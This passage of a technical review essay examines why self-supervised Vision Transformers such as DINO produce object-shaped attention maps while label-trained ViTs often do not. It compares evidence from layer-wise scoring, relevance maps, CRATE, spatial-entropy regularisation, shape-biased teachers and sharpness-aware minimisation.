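| Hidden crop lies inside the complete one | 57.6 |

The low score for identical crops seems to come from copying rather than from the lack of a second view, so the much better result with different crops is weaker evidence for the crop-matching explanation than it first appears. When the crops are identical, the decoder can copy each hidden patch from the same position in the complete crop, and the network needs to learn very little about the picture. The original MAE also works from a single crop but has no complete version to copy from, and it scores 52.1 on this test in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, though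 with the larger ViT-B/16 and longer training.

Cropping matters little in SiamMAE, where the frames already differ. SiamMAE scores 55.5 without cropping or flipping and 56.6 with both. Colour distortion, which DINO, BYOL and MoCo all use, lowers the scores of both SiamMAE and CropMAE. These video scores measure patch tokens, not the class token's attention, but they make it hard to argue that networks learn about objects from heavy image distortion.

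The single-image methods are the most serious difficulty for this argument. Walmer and colleagues found that MAE and BEiT produce class-token masks about as good as DINO's. Neither method compares two crops, so step 2 doesn't apply to them.

A defender of the crop-matching explanation could say that reconstruction leads to similar masks for a different reason, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The defender could instead widen the explanation. Balestriero and LeCun count masking as another way to create different views of an image, alongside cropping and blurring. Crop matching and reconstruction would then both be cases of predicting one part of a picture from another. Patches of a dog are more useful for predicting each other than for predicting the lawn, so a network that learns such relations may give the dog's patches similar vectors.

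This wider version covers all the successful methods, but it explains less. Almost any training on images alone involves predicting one part of an image from another, so the idea does little to distinguish methods that should produce masks from those that shouldn't. It also doesn't explain what goes wrong when models are trained with labels.

### The missing control with labels

The successful methods all learn from images or video alone, without labels, and they usually crop at random. Supervised training on ImageNet also uses photographs and random crops, so the labels appear to be the difference.

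The absence of labels can't fully explain the masks, since DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, also trains without labels but doesn't produce clean maps. The networks in the 2021 comparison also differed in more than labels. For instance, the supervised network was trained with CutMix, so its class token had to gather information from pieces of two unrelated photographs. This could scatter its attention even if labels themselves are harmless.

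A controlled test would keep the crops, distortions and loss of a method such as DINO or MoCo and change only how it forms pairs. The network would match crops of two photographs from the same class instead of two crops of one photograph. Supervised contrastive learning already does much the same by pulling together the vectors of all images that share a label.

The result would help distinguish the two views because they imply different scores. Two photographs of terriers both show a terrier but usually have different backgrounds, so if the masks come from matching whatever the crops share, pairs chosen by label should give masks at least as good as DINO's, and possibly better. If labels themselves are harmful, the score should drop towards the supervised network's 27.3. Nobody seems to have published mask scores for a ViT trained from scratch in this way, though such an experiment may exist.

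*Supervised Masked Knowledge Distillation for Few-Shot Transformers* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) is the closest substitute. It adapts self-distillation to labels by drawing two images from the same class. The student receives a partly hidden view of one image, the teacher receives a view of the other, and the student's class-token output has to match the teacher's. A second loss pairs each patch with the most similar patch in the other image and makes their outputs match.

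Lin and colleagues show that, in a network trained with their method, the class token's last-layer attention concentrates on the foreground object. This network attends more to the object, especially its most distinctive parts, than one that had the same start but then trained on an ordinary classification loss. Both networks trained on labels, so the comparison suggests that how labels enter the loss affects where the network attends.

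But it isn't a clean control, because neither network learned from labels alone. Both began with 1,200 epochs of self-supervised training using iBOT, a relative of DINO that also predicts hidden patches, followed by only 60 epochs with labels, so the maps may be left over from the first stage. Lin and colleagues couldn't easily leave that stage out. When they trained with their own loss from random weights, accuracy at telling apart five new classes from one example each fell from 74.3 to 33.1 per cent (guessing would give 20). They suspect that the patch loss can't find sensible pairs in an untrained network. A version with the class-token loss alone would avoid that problem and be much closer to the missing experiment.

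## The view that labels spoil late attention but not early grouping

The 2021 attention test scored only the last layer, so a supervised ViT could fail it even if its middle layers separate objects from the background. If they do, training with labels harms segmentation much less than the 2021 scores suggest. Most of the later evidence supports this view.

### Scoring every layer

Walmer and colleagues compared six ViT-B/16 models: CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3 (a version of MoCo for ViTs), MAE, BEiT and one trained on class labels. They made masks by keeping 60 per cent of the class token's attention weight, as Caron and colleagues did, but for every head in every layer. They scored the masks against the object outlines in PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with the parts of each object marked, and plotted the best head's score for each layer. The results on COCO, a collection of everyday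 scenes, were very similar.

In all six models, the attention maps' overlap with the object levels off around layers 3 to 6. In the label-trained model and CLIP, it then drops sharply near the middle of the network. MoCo, MAE and BEiT produce masks comparable to DINO's, although BEiT's last-layer maps follow objects poorly. Walmer and colleagues think this is because BEiT has no separate decoder, so its last layers have to do the reconstruction.

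Walmer and colleagues published these scores only as curves. Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, give exact scores from a similar test on PASCAL VOC. They compared DINO with three ViT-B/16 models trained on labels: DeiT-III, which uses a simplified training recipe; DeiT-Distilled, which also learns from a convolutional network; and FlexiViT, which trains with patches of varying size.

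| Model | IoU in last layer | IoU in best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 30.95 | 39.20 | 6 |
| DeiT-III | 17.04 | 43.84 | 8 |
| DeiT-Distilled | 14.65 | 35.71 | 6 |
| FlexiViT | 21.72 | 41.10 | 8 |

In the last layer, DINO leads by 9 to 16 points. In the best layer, two of the three supervised models overtake it and the other is 3.5 points behind. DINO's own maps also get worse after layer 6, by about 8 points, but the supervised models lose between 19 and 27. (DINO's 30.95 is well below the 45.9 that Caron and colleagues reported for the smaller ViT-S/16, so these scores are best compared only with each other.)

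The supervised models don't catch up with DINO on every measure. Wróbel and colleagues also calculated the share of attention that falls inside the annotators' box on ImageNet photographs. DINO's lead on this measure shrinks from 13–15 points in the last layer to 5–9 in the best layer. The supervised models peak between layers 6 and 10 on the two measures, so "middle-layer grouping" would be more accurate than "early grouping".

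### What replaces the objects

In the later layers of the label-trained model and CLIP, a few patches in seemingly arbitrary places receive much of the attention. Walmer and colleagues call these sparse repeating patterns because the same patches recur across heads and layers. Their positions change from image to image, and both the class token and the patch tokens attend to them. Many of these patches are probably high-norm tokens, which have unusually long vectors and attract attention. Sometimes the object is still faintly visible in the attention map.

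CLIP also has these patterns, and its only image distortion during training was a random square crop, so CutMix isn't necessary to produce them. This eases the concern that CutMix might have scattered the supervised network's attention in the 2021 comparison. CLIP learned from captions rather than class labels, so a fixed list of classes isn't necessary for the patterns either.

Walmer and colleagues suggest that scene parsing is complete by these layers, which then form the final decision. Their other results fit this. The nearest-neighbour accuracy of both models rises sharply in the last few layers, whereas DINO and MoCo build up class information earlier. In the video test, which depends on spatial detail in the patch tokens, the label-trained model does best at layer 8 and DINO at layer 12.

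But DINO also has to produce an output from its class token, and its late attention mostly stays on the object, so forming a decision can't be the whole explanation. Something about labels or captions would also have to let attention move off the object before the network produces its output.

Researchers could test the hypothesis in a trained supervised ViT by replacing the class token's late attention with the map from layer 6, or by blocking attention to the few favoured patches. If the classification depends on information in those patches, accuracy should fall sharply. If accuracy barely changes, the patterns are probably a by-product.

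Wróbel and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They first measured how much patch vectors vary over short distances in the image. In DINO, this variation decreases over the first seven layers and then stays roughly level, while in DeiT-III it grows. Attention steps tend to reduce it in both models. The growth in DeiT-III comes from the small networks that transform each token separately, mainly in layers 5 to 8. DeiT-III's attention masks are best at about this depth and deteriorate just after it.

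They then retrained only these small networks and the final classifier, leaving every attention parameter frozen. The new loss penalised any increase in fine variation from one layer to the next, changes in the orientation of the variation, and departures from the original model's outputs. Training took about 1,300 steps of 64 images each, for a total of about 83,000 images, or 6.5 per cent of ImageNet.

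| Model | Last-layer IoU before | Last-layer IoU after | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 17.04 | 40.16 | 0.4 |
| DeiT-Distilled | 14.65 | 33.26 | 0.1 |
| FlexiViT | 21.72 | 37.60 | 0.3 |

All three now score above DINO in the last layer. The learned maps that produce queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention changed only because its inputs did. Accuracy fell very little when the poor late attention was removed, so it is also hard to argue that classification requires it. But the experiment doesn't show that the original patterns were useless, since the retrained networks may have found another way to reach the same decision. The penalty also favours smooth patch vectors, which may make attention smoother and help it cover large objects, though the penalty contains no information about where the objects are.

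Other networks can benefit from using a supervised model's attention unchanged. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026), students that adopted a trained teacher's attention patterns gained up to 13.9 points of accuracy with DeiT teachers, while one DINOv2 teacher lowered its students' accuracy by 5.1 points. Some of the benefit could come from DeiT's middle layers, where the maps are good, so these results don't show that the attention patterns in the late layers help.

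### What the decision depends on

A supervised ViT may still be classifying the bird when its late layers attend to a patch of sky. The patch may have little effect on the class score, or it may carry information about the bird from earlier layers.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a method that accounts for this. It starts from the score of one class and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each step so that the total stays the same. This gives every attention weight a relevance R. The method multiplies R by the gradient ∇A, which measures how much the class score would change if that weight changed slightly. It then drops the negative products, averages over heads, and multiplies the results across all B layers:

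Āᵇ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aᵇ ⊙ Rᵇ)⁺, C = Ā¹ · Ā² · … · Āᴮ

Here ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, ⁺ sets negative entries to zero, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that bypasses the attention step. The class token's row of C is the relevance map. Attention rollout uses the plain attention weights instead, so it gives the same map for every class.

The gradient can change a map's score even when the network and its attention stay the same. In the earlier map of the 16-patch photograph, which scored 0.20 at the 60 per cent threshold, one background patch had half the weight and each of the four object patches had 0.125. If the class score rises by 4 per unit of weight on an object patch but by only 0.2 per unit on the background patch, a simplified version of the method that multiplies attention by gradient gives each object patch 0.5 and the background patch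 0.1. The mask then consists of three object patches and scores 0.75.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method with a label-trained ViT-B on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with object outlines, thresholding each map at its mean. Raw attention from the last layer had a mean IoU of 46.4, rollout 55.4, and their method 62.0. Their method still reached 59.9 when applied to the last layer alone, so most of its improvement over raw attention doesn't depend on the good maps in the middle layers. Even in the last layer, the connections that matter for the decision fall largely on the object, but this is hard to see in the raw weights.

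Good overlap with the object doesn't prove that the network relies on those pixels, so Chefer and colleagues also hid pixels and measured the loss of accuracy. They hid between 10 and 90 per cent of each image and averaged the accuracy over that range. When they hid the most relevant pixels first, average accuracy was 17.0 per cent with their maps and 24.0 per cent with raw attention. When they hid the least relevant pixels first, it was 54.2 per cent with their maps and 45.6 per cent with raw attention. Their maps are therefore better than raw attention at identifying the pixels the network needs. Networks don't ordinarily train on partly hidden photographs, which may affect all of these figures, but this applies to both kinds of map.

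Relevance maps have an advantage over DINO's attention maps because they use the score of a particular class. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) used the same photographs and threshold to score raw last-layer attention, averaged over heads. DeiT III scored 38.2, CLIP 47.1 and DINOv2 52.4. A supervised ViT can thus give better masks through relevance than DINOv2 gives through raw attention, but only after someone has chosen a class.

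*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) found that relevance maps from Chefer's method generally had better IoU than raw attention on medical images, but raw attention was better at pointing to the single most important location. In the same study, DINO's maps didn't consistently beat those of supervised or MAE models.

### Adding labels to a self-supervised model

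If labels spoil late attention, they should also do so in a network whose attention maps initially segment objects well. The direct test would be to train the original DINO further on ImageNet labels and score every layer during training. The last-layer score should fall towards that of a supervised model, while the score at layer 6 should not fall much. No one seems to have run this test, and the closest existing experiments give conflicting results.

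Choy and Leong, in *Do Self-Supervised Vision Models Learn What Experts See?*, fine-tuned several ViT-B models to recognise the architectural style of churches. They then measured how much the most attended tenth of each of 139 other photographs overlapped with boxes that experts had drawn around telling features, such as portals and arches. Full fine-tuning barely changed this overlap for DINOv2 and DINOv3, by at most 0.012 for any style, and the same head remained the best in each model.

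Fine-tuning on labels improved CLIP's late attention maps. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's best head was in the fifth layer and no head in the last layer scored above 0.034, which fits the drop that Walmer and colleagues found. After fine-tuning, the best head in the last layer scored 0.105. So training on labels doesn't always move late attention away from the relevant parts of a picture, and may even move it toward them.

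However, this is weak evidence about ImageNet training. The whole collection has fewer than 9,500 churches, so the networks were trained on far fewer labelled images than an ImageNet model is. The boxes also mark parts of a building rather than its outline, and training to classify church styles should direct attention to those parts.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, found that labels do cause harm, though they tested sensitivity to layout rather than attention masks. They gave each network a photograph and two scrambled versions that kept its local textures but not its layout. The network passed if its vector for the original differed most from the other two. In label-trained ViTs, some heads in the earlier layers passed almost every time, but performance declined with depth. In MAE, it hardly declined.

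Li and colleagues compared MAE and CLIP models before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, and the fine-tuned versions did worse. In a CLIP ViT-L, the loss was in the last few layers. This is the best evidence that labels themselves change late processing, because it compares a network with its own earlier state. The lost ability was partly recoverable. In a model pretrained like MAE and then fine-tuned on labels, keeping only the strongest 20 per cent of activations raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6. As in the experiment by Wróbel and colleagues, the information was still present after label training, but in a form that the usual measurement did not detect.

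*Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches performed worse at later segmentation after an intermediate round of classification training. The reason remains uncertain. The proposed explanation is that patch vectors become too similar across the image, but their similarity fell off with distance in nearly the same way before and after the classification training.

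### More data and lucky heads

The label-trained model in Walmer and colleagues' study learned first from ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, and then from standard ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. CLIP learned from 400 million images. The four models without the late drop learned only from standard ImageNet, so the drop could come from the amount of data rather than from labels or captions.

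Models trained only on ImageNet can also have poor late maps. The supervised ViT in the 2021 comparison was trained only on ImageNet, as was the DeiT III model that Nozawa and colleagues scored at 38.2, well below CLIP. DeiT-Distilled, also trained only on ImageNet, has good maps in its middle layers and poor ones in its last layer.

Patch size is harder to dismiss. Walmer and colleagues found much better late masks in a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, which has 49 patches per image instead of 196. That model was also trained on captions, so captions alone don't produce the full effect. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the sparse patterns may be a sign of overfitting, since the patterns are weaker in models with fewer tokens.

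The other objection is that the best head in a layer may score well only by luck. Suppose an object fills a quarter of a 14 × 14 grid and a mask consists of 118 patches chosen at random, which is what a flat map would keep. One such mask scores about 0.21 on average, the best of 12 about 0.26, and the best of 144 about 0.29. Choosing from all layers instead of one therefore adds about 3 points by luck, whereas the best layer beats the last by 19 to 27 points in the three supervised models.

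Real attention maps are smoother than random masks, so their scores are easier to misread. A head that always attends to the middle of the image can score well without detecting the object. If its mask covers the central 60 per cent of the image, and the object fills a quarter of the image and lies entirely inside the mask, the score is 0.25/0.60, or 0.42. That is about as high as the best layers score in the VOC test. VOC objects are often off-centre, so a fixed central mask would do worse in practice. How much worse matters for deciding whether the middle layers really group objects, so scoring such a mask on the same photographs would give a better baseline than an untrained network.

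## The view that architecture or regularisation is enough

The late attention maps of supervised ViTs follow objects poorly, but the class labels may not be the cause. Training on labels may leave late attention unconstrained, so that some other part of the design determines where it falls. Four groups kept the labels but changed the network's layers, the loss, the teacher or the optimiser, and all four report attention maps that follow objects better. How strongly each result suggests that labels are not the cause depends on whether the change itself gave the network information about objects.

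### How CRATE groups tokens

CRATE has the same patches, class token and stack of layers as a ViT, but Yu and colleagues derive both steps of each layer from one objective. They assume that the tokens of an image lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat slices of the space of token vectors. Each attention head has one subspace, learned in training. A layer should move the tokens towards these subspaces without collapsing them all together, and set most of the numbers in each token to zero.

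The objective uses the coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to store the tokens at a given precision ε. Wen, Huang and Li (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, build on the same objective and write the coding rate as

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

for N tokens of length d, stacked as the columns of Z. Tokens that resemble each other cost less to store. With ε = 1, two unit vectors in a plane cost 1 bit if they are at right angles and 0.79 bits if they point the same way. The full objective is to maximise

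R(Z) − Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term keeps the tokens as a whole spread out. The second measures how much storage they need after the matrix Uₖ projects them onto each head's subspace, and the third counts their non-zero entries.

CRATE's attention step approximates one step of gradient descent on the second term. For head k, it computes

(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

An ordinary attention head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but here Uₖ serves as all three. The class token's weight on patch i is therefore proportional to exp(Uₖᵀzᵢ · Uₖᵀz_CLS), so the class token attends most to patches that resemble it within the subspace spanned by Uₖ. In an ordinary ViT, the query matrix can turn the class token into almost any query, including one that matches patches unlike the class token. Yu and colleagues mention that Geoffrey Hinton had also suggested making the three matrices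 equal, in a 2021 paper on how networks might represent parts and wholes.

The second step replaces the small network that transforms each token separately:

ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

Here D is a learned matrix and η is a step size. Subtracting ηλ lowers every entry, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only the larger entries stay nonzero.

These formulas contain no reference to outlines, neighbouring patches or the centre of the picture, but the design does favour grouping. It is based on the assumption that tokens form groups, and it makes the class token attend by resemblance, which helps it select a whole group at once. Yu and colleagues therefore built in a tendency to group patches, but not the information that a dog's patches belong together.

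### CRATE's scores

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs on the 21,841 class labels of ImageNet-21k for 90 epochs, using the same optimiser. The only changes to the images were resizing, centre cropping and random flipping. The table shows the mean IoU of the networks' masks on PASCAL VOC 2012.

| Network and training | Small (S/8) | Base (B/8) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
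| CRATE, labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ViT, DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

These scores come from the rule that keeps 60 per cent of the patches, whatever their weights, so the usable range is narrow. For an object that fills 16 per cent of the image, a random mask of this size scores about 14 and a perfect attention map only about 27. The supervised ViT-S/8 scores close to the random mask, and the small DINO model scores close to the perfect map. Real objects vary in size, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that CRATE-S/8's gain of 9.8 points over the supervised ViT is large. That gain covers about three quarters of the distance to DINO.

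At the larger size, CRATE closes just over half of that gap. CRATE doesn't improve with size, while the ordinary supervised ViT gains 5.1 points, about half of what the small model gains from switching to CRATE's design. CRATE is also unlikely to score well just because it is a smaller network. CRATE-B has less than half as many parameters as ViT-B, but the smaller ordinary ViT has worse masks than the larger one.

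The training recipe helps rule out two other explanations. The ordinary ViTs scored poorly even though they were trained without CutMix or Mixup, which supports the evidence from CLIP that attention maps can be poor without mixed images. CRATE was trained without random crops, so a network doesn't need training on partial views of an object to develop object-shaped attention.

It is less clear whether CRATE creates grouping that an ordinary ViT lacks or only preserves it to the end of the network. Wróbel and colleagues found good maps in the middle layers of other supervised ViTs, and Yu and colleagues don't report attention scores for every layer. Some of Yu and colleagues' pictures compare CRATE's second-to-last layer with the ViT's last. If the ordinary ViT had good maps at layer 8, CRATE's advantage would be mainly in the late layers.

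### Which part of CRATE matters?

Yu and colleagues also trained two hybrids at the small size, each combining one of CRATE's two steps with one ordinary step. The table gives their mask scores on VOC and detection scores on COCO.

| Attention step | Second step | VOC mask score | COCO detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared matrix | Sparsifying | 23.9 | 2.1 |
| One shared matrix | Ordinary | 22.0 | 0.2 |
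| Ordinary | Sparsifying | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 14.1 | 0.1 |

The shared matrix improves the masks more than the sparsifying step does, adding 7.9 points on its own compared with 4.3. Together the two changes add 9.8 points, less than the 12.2-point sum of their separate gains, perhaps because the scores are approaching their ceiling. Yu and colleagues also show clear object shapes in the maps of every variant with the shared matrix.

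The detection scores follow a different pattern, with almost no gain from either change alone. These scores come from MaskCut, which doesn't use the class token. It measures the similarity between every pair of patches, sets weak similarities to zero, and repeatedly splits the patches into two groups to find up to three objects. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. Here, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotators' box is at least 0.5.

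So the shared matrix can give the class token a good map without producing patch vectors that MaskCut can separate. One possible reason is that attention by resemblance changes how the class token selects patches more than it changes the patch vectors. Another is that MaskCut uses the same cut-off, 0.15, for every network, which may suit some networks' vectors better than others'.

The detection scores are also somewhat unstable. CRATE-S/8 scores 2.1 in this comparison but 2.9 in the paper's main results, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. This difference is larger than any gain from either change alone, but small compared with the gap to DINO.

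Yu and colleagues also ran MaskCut on the patches of each layer. CRATE's scores rise with depth, as expected from its design. The scores of an ordinary ViT-B/8 rise slightly in the later layers but stay far lower. This is some evidence that CRATE does more than preserve the grouping present in the middle layers of any ViT, although the test used patch similarities rather than the class token's attention.

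Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, add a CRATE model trained with DINO. This makes it possible to compare both architectures under both kinds of training, again by detection score on COCO:

| Network | Trained on labels | Trained with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| CRATE-B/8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Replacing labels with DINO raises the ViT's score by 4.3 points but CRATE's by only 0.6, so the harm to patch grouping associated with labels seems to depend on the architecture. But CRATE also scores lower than the ViT when both train with DINO. Its design may limit how well patches separate under any kind of training, which would also make the difference between labels and DINO small.

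The benefit for CRATE is even smaller when measured by average precision for whole object masks over a range of IoU thresholds. CRATE scores 1.0 with either kind of training, compared with 1.8 for the DINO-trained ViT. Architecture can thus replace only part of what training without labels does for a ViT.

The redesign also lowers accuracy. After fine-tuning on standard ImageNet, CRATE-B classifies 79.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 85.8 per cent for ViT-B. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that CRATE still trails ordinary transformers, though later work has narrowed the gap on some vision tasks.

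### A loss that rewards connected regions

Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, took a more direct route. They noticed that DINO's thresholded attention maps consist of a few large regions, while supervised maps break up into many small ones. Most objects appear in a photograph as one connected region, or as a few when something stands in front of them. So they added a loss that penalises scattered attention. For each head in the last layer, it works as follows:

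1. Compute the score between the class token's query and every patch's key, before the softmax.
2. Subtract the mean score from every patch's score and set negative results to zero.
3. Join the remaining patches into connected regions, counting diagonal neighbours as connected.
4. Divide each region's total score by the total for all regions, which gives it a share Pⱼ.
5. Compute the entropy, −Σⱼ Pⱼ log Pⱼ.

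The entropy is lowest, at 0, when one region has the whole score. With natural logarithms, two equal regions give 0.69 and four give 1.39. A 90/10 split between two regions gives 0.33, so a small stray region is penalised less than an even split. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labels plus 0.01 times this entropy, averaged over the heads.

The first step avoids the softmax because Peruzzo and colleagues found that the network could otherwise minimise the entropy trivially. Its query and key vectors grew longer until the softmax put nearly all the weight on a single patch, which is a connected region with zero entropy but a useless object map.

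Peruzzo and colleagues also changed the network's last layer, removing the skip connection around the attention step and a normalisation step. The patch tokens leaving that layer then depend entirely on the output of the attention step. They call the whole method spatial attention-based regularisation (SAR).

The SAR study applied the 2021 attention test to a ViT-S/16, with the threshold at 60 per cent. The Jaccard index was 19.18 with ordinary supervised training and 31.19 with SAR. The ordinary network scored about 8 points below the supervised ViT-S/16 in the DINO paper, so comparing SAR's 31.19 with DINO's 45.9 would be unwise. The 12.0-point gain within the study is more informative.

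However, these mask scores don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the altered layer, because there are none for either change alone. In classification on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the loss alone raised accuracy by 0.56 points, the altered layer alone by 1.5, and both together by 2.5. The masks might also improve most when the two changes are combined.

Peruzzo and colleagues acknowledge that they built in by hand the general fact that objects are connected, but they did not supply the position or outline of any object. A compact region of lawn has the same entropy as a compact region of dog, so the new loss does not favour either. Some other part of training, probably the label loss, must draw the region towards the dog. In one of their examples, the four largest regions cover two parts of a bear behind a tree and the bear's reflection in a river.

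A simpler loss that penalised differences in attention between neighbouring patches gave blurred, more uniform maps and much worse results, so smoothness alone isn't enough. Attention should change sharply at an object's edge, and this loss penalises that change.

SAR also raised accuracy on standard ImageNet, from 79.8 to 80.7 per cent. This result, like the retraining by Wróbel and colleagues, suggests that classification doesn't need scattered attention. The supervised training included CutMix and Mixup, so a network can develop compact maps even when trained on mixed images.

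A similar approach works without labels. Nozawa and colleagues added losses on the attention of DINOv2 and showed the effect on a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box. In the original model, every head attended at least partly to the box. With one added loss, several heads each attended mainly to one doughnut. With a second, another head picked out the box and avoided the doughnuts. Direct regularisation can therefore improve attention even in a model trained without labels, where labels can't have caused the flaws.

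### Learning from a shape-biased teacher

Naseer and colleagues changed what the network had to recognise by using a stylised version of ImageNet, which removes the local texture of each photograph but keeps the overall shapes and the class labels. A patch of fur no longer identifies a dog, so a classifier has to rely more on the shape of the whole animal.

Some ViTs were trained directly on the stylised images. Others also learned from a teacher, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. They had an extra shape token that learned from the teacher's predictions, while the class token learned from the labels. In both cases, the only human annotation was one class label per image.

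The table shows the Jaccard index of the last-layer maps on VOC 2012 for DeiT-S and the smaller DeiT-T. It also lists DeiT-S's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and its shape bias, the share of its correct decisions based on shape rather than texture.

| Training and token | DeiT-T mask score | DeiT-S mask score | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | DeiT-S shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, class token | 32.2 | 29.2 | 79.8 | – |
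| Stylised images, class token | 29.4 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 0.93 |
| Shape teacher, class token | 40.0 | 42.0 | 75.3 | 0.39 |
| Shape teacher, shape token | 42.2 | 42.4 | 67.7 | 0.47 |

Training with the shape teacher raises the mask score of DeiT-S's class token by 12.8 points. The resulting score is the highest for a label-trained network among these four cases, although the 90 per cent threshold makes it hard to compare with scores from other studies. The shape token scores only slightly higher, so the improvement isn't confined to the token that learns from the teacher.

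Naseer and colleagues attribute the masks to the network's ability to encode shape, but their results only partly support this. A preference for shape may help, but a stronger preference doesn't reliably give better masks. The DeiT-S trained directly on stylised images has by far the strongest shape bias, 0.93, yet its masks score 4.5 points lower than those of the student's class token, whose shape bias is 0.39. Training DeiT-T on stylised images lowers its mask score from 32.2 to 29.4.

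Perhaps the student benefits simply from having a convolutional teacher, since convolutional networks build in an assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The results of Wróbel and colleagues make this less likely. Of their three supervised models, DeiT-Distilled had the worst last-layer masks, even though its teacher was a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. But it was a larger ViT and was tested differently, so it isn't a proper control. The missing control is a DeiT-S taught by an ordinary ResNet-50 and scored in the same way as the student of the shape-biased ResNet-50.

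The shape information in this case comes from people's choice of training pictures. They chose the pictures to make texture count for less, but they marked no outlines and put no loss on attention, so the method is less direct than SAR. It also lowers accuracy. The student's class token is 4.5 points less accurate than an ordinary DeiT-S, and the network trained only on stylised images loses 27.3 points.

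Yu and colleagues describe CRATE as the first supervised vision model with emergent segmentation, but Naseer and colleagues had reported good masks from label-trained networks two years earlier. Those networks learned from a shape-biased teacher, so one could argue that their masks are less emergent than CRATE's. Even so, CRATE was only the first to produce such masks through a redesign of the layers.

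### Changing only the optimiser

The change least related to objects comes from Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021). In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, they kept the ordinary ViT, photographs, labels and cross-entropy loss, and changed only the optimiser.

An ordinary optimiser looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). That low point may be very narrow, so that a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

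minimise over w the largest value of L(w + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM estimates it by moving a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient at that worse point and uses it to update the original weights. Each update needs two forward and backward passes instead of one, which roughly doubles the training compute.

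For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 74.6 to 79.9 per cent and reduced the steepest curvature of the loss around the final weights from 738.8 to 20.9. For attention, Chen and colleagues provide only pictures, which show a ViT-S/16's class-token attention in the last layer, averaged over all heads. They describe the SAM maps as visually improved but do not report how much the maps overlap with object outlines.

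SAM gives the network no information about objects, so a high mask score would be strong evidence that training with labels doesn't harm segmentation. Pictures of attention maps can't provide that evidence, especially since averaging over heads could make a map look better just because one bad head improved. Chen and colleagues released their trained models, so someone could run the 2021 attention test on them without training new ones.

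In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained another ViT-B/16 that would be a useful comparison for such a test, using Mixup and other strong image distortions but not SAM. It reached 79.6 per cent accuracy, almost the same as with SAM, but its steepest curvature was 1,659.3. If flatter minima lead to better attention, the SAM model should have clearly better masks. If the two models' masks score alike, the improvement in the pictures probably comes more from better classification than from flatness.

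Chen and colleagues also trained ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 from scratch for 350 epochs with supervised contrastive learning, with and without SAM, but reported only accuracy. Mask scores for the models trained without SAM would largely supply the missing control, in which a network matches photographs by their labels.

### Which results count against the labels?

The stronger version of the claim that labels prevent object-shaped attention is that a network can't both learn labels and have such attention in its late layers. Measured scores for shape distillation, CRATE and SAR all contradict this. SAR is enough to reject it, even though Peruzzo and colleagues designed the loss to produce compact maps, because the network produced them and learned the labels better than before.

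The weaker version is that training with labels moves attention off the object unless something counteracts it. SAR can't refute this, because its loss could be what counteracts the effect. Shape distillation is better evidence, since nothing in it acts on the attention maps directly. But it changes what the network must learn, so it shows that some kinds of label training give good maps and leaves open whether the usual kind makes them worse.

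CRATE is the best measured evidence against the weaker version. It is trained on ordinary photographs and labels with the usual classification loss, yet it gives much better masks than a ViT trained in the same way. If labels push attention away from objects, CRATE's redesigned layers must counteract that effect without explicit information about what an object is. A simpler explanation is that labels only loosely constrain attention in the late layers, and ordinary ViT layers let it drift. The weaker version could still hold if attention by resemblance strongly counteracts the effect of labels, and the existing scores can't rule that out.

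The evidence from CRATE would be stronger if another group had repeated the comparison. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book, calls CRATE's attention maps a "truly extraordinary result" but gives the same COCO scores for CRATE-S/8 as the 2023 paper. Wen and colleagues, at a different university, derived a faster attention mechanism from the same principle. Their mechanism compresses a small set of representative vectors and passes the result back to all tokens. CRATE's attention is the special case in which every token represents itself. They scored the class token's attention on VOC 2012 in their own networks and in CRATE-S, but not in an ordinary supervised ViT.

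The evidence for the 9.8-point gap between CRATE-S/8 and the supervised ViT-S/8 therefore still comes from one group's training runs. A good replication would train an ordinary ViT and a copy with one shared matrix per head several times each on standard ImageNet, and score every layer by the share of attention weight rather than the share of patches. This would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule, and whether the shared matrix improves the maps throughout the network or only stops them from deteriorating near the end.

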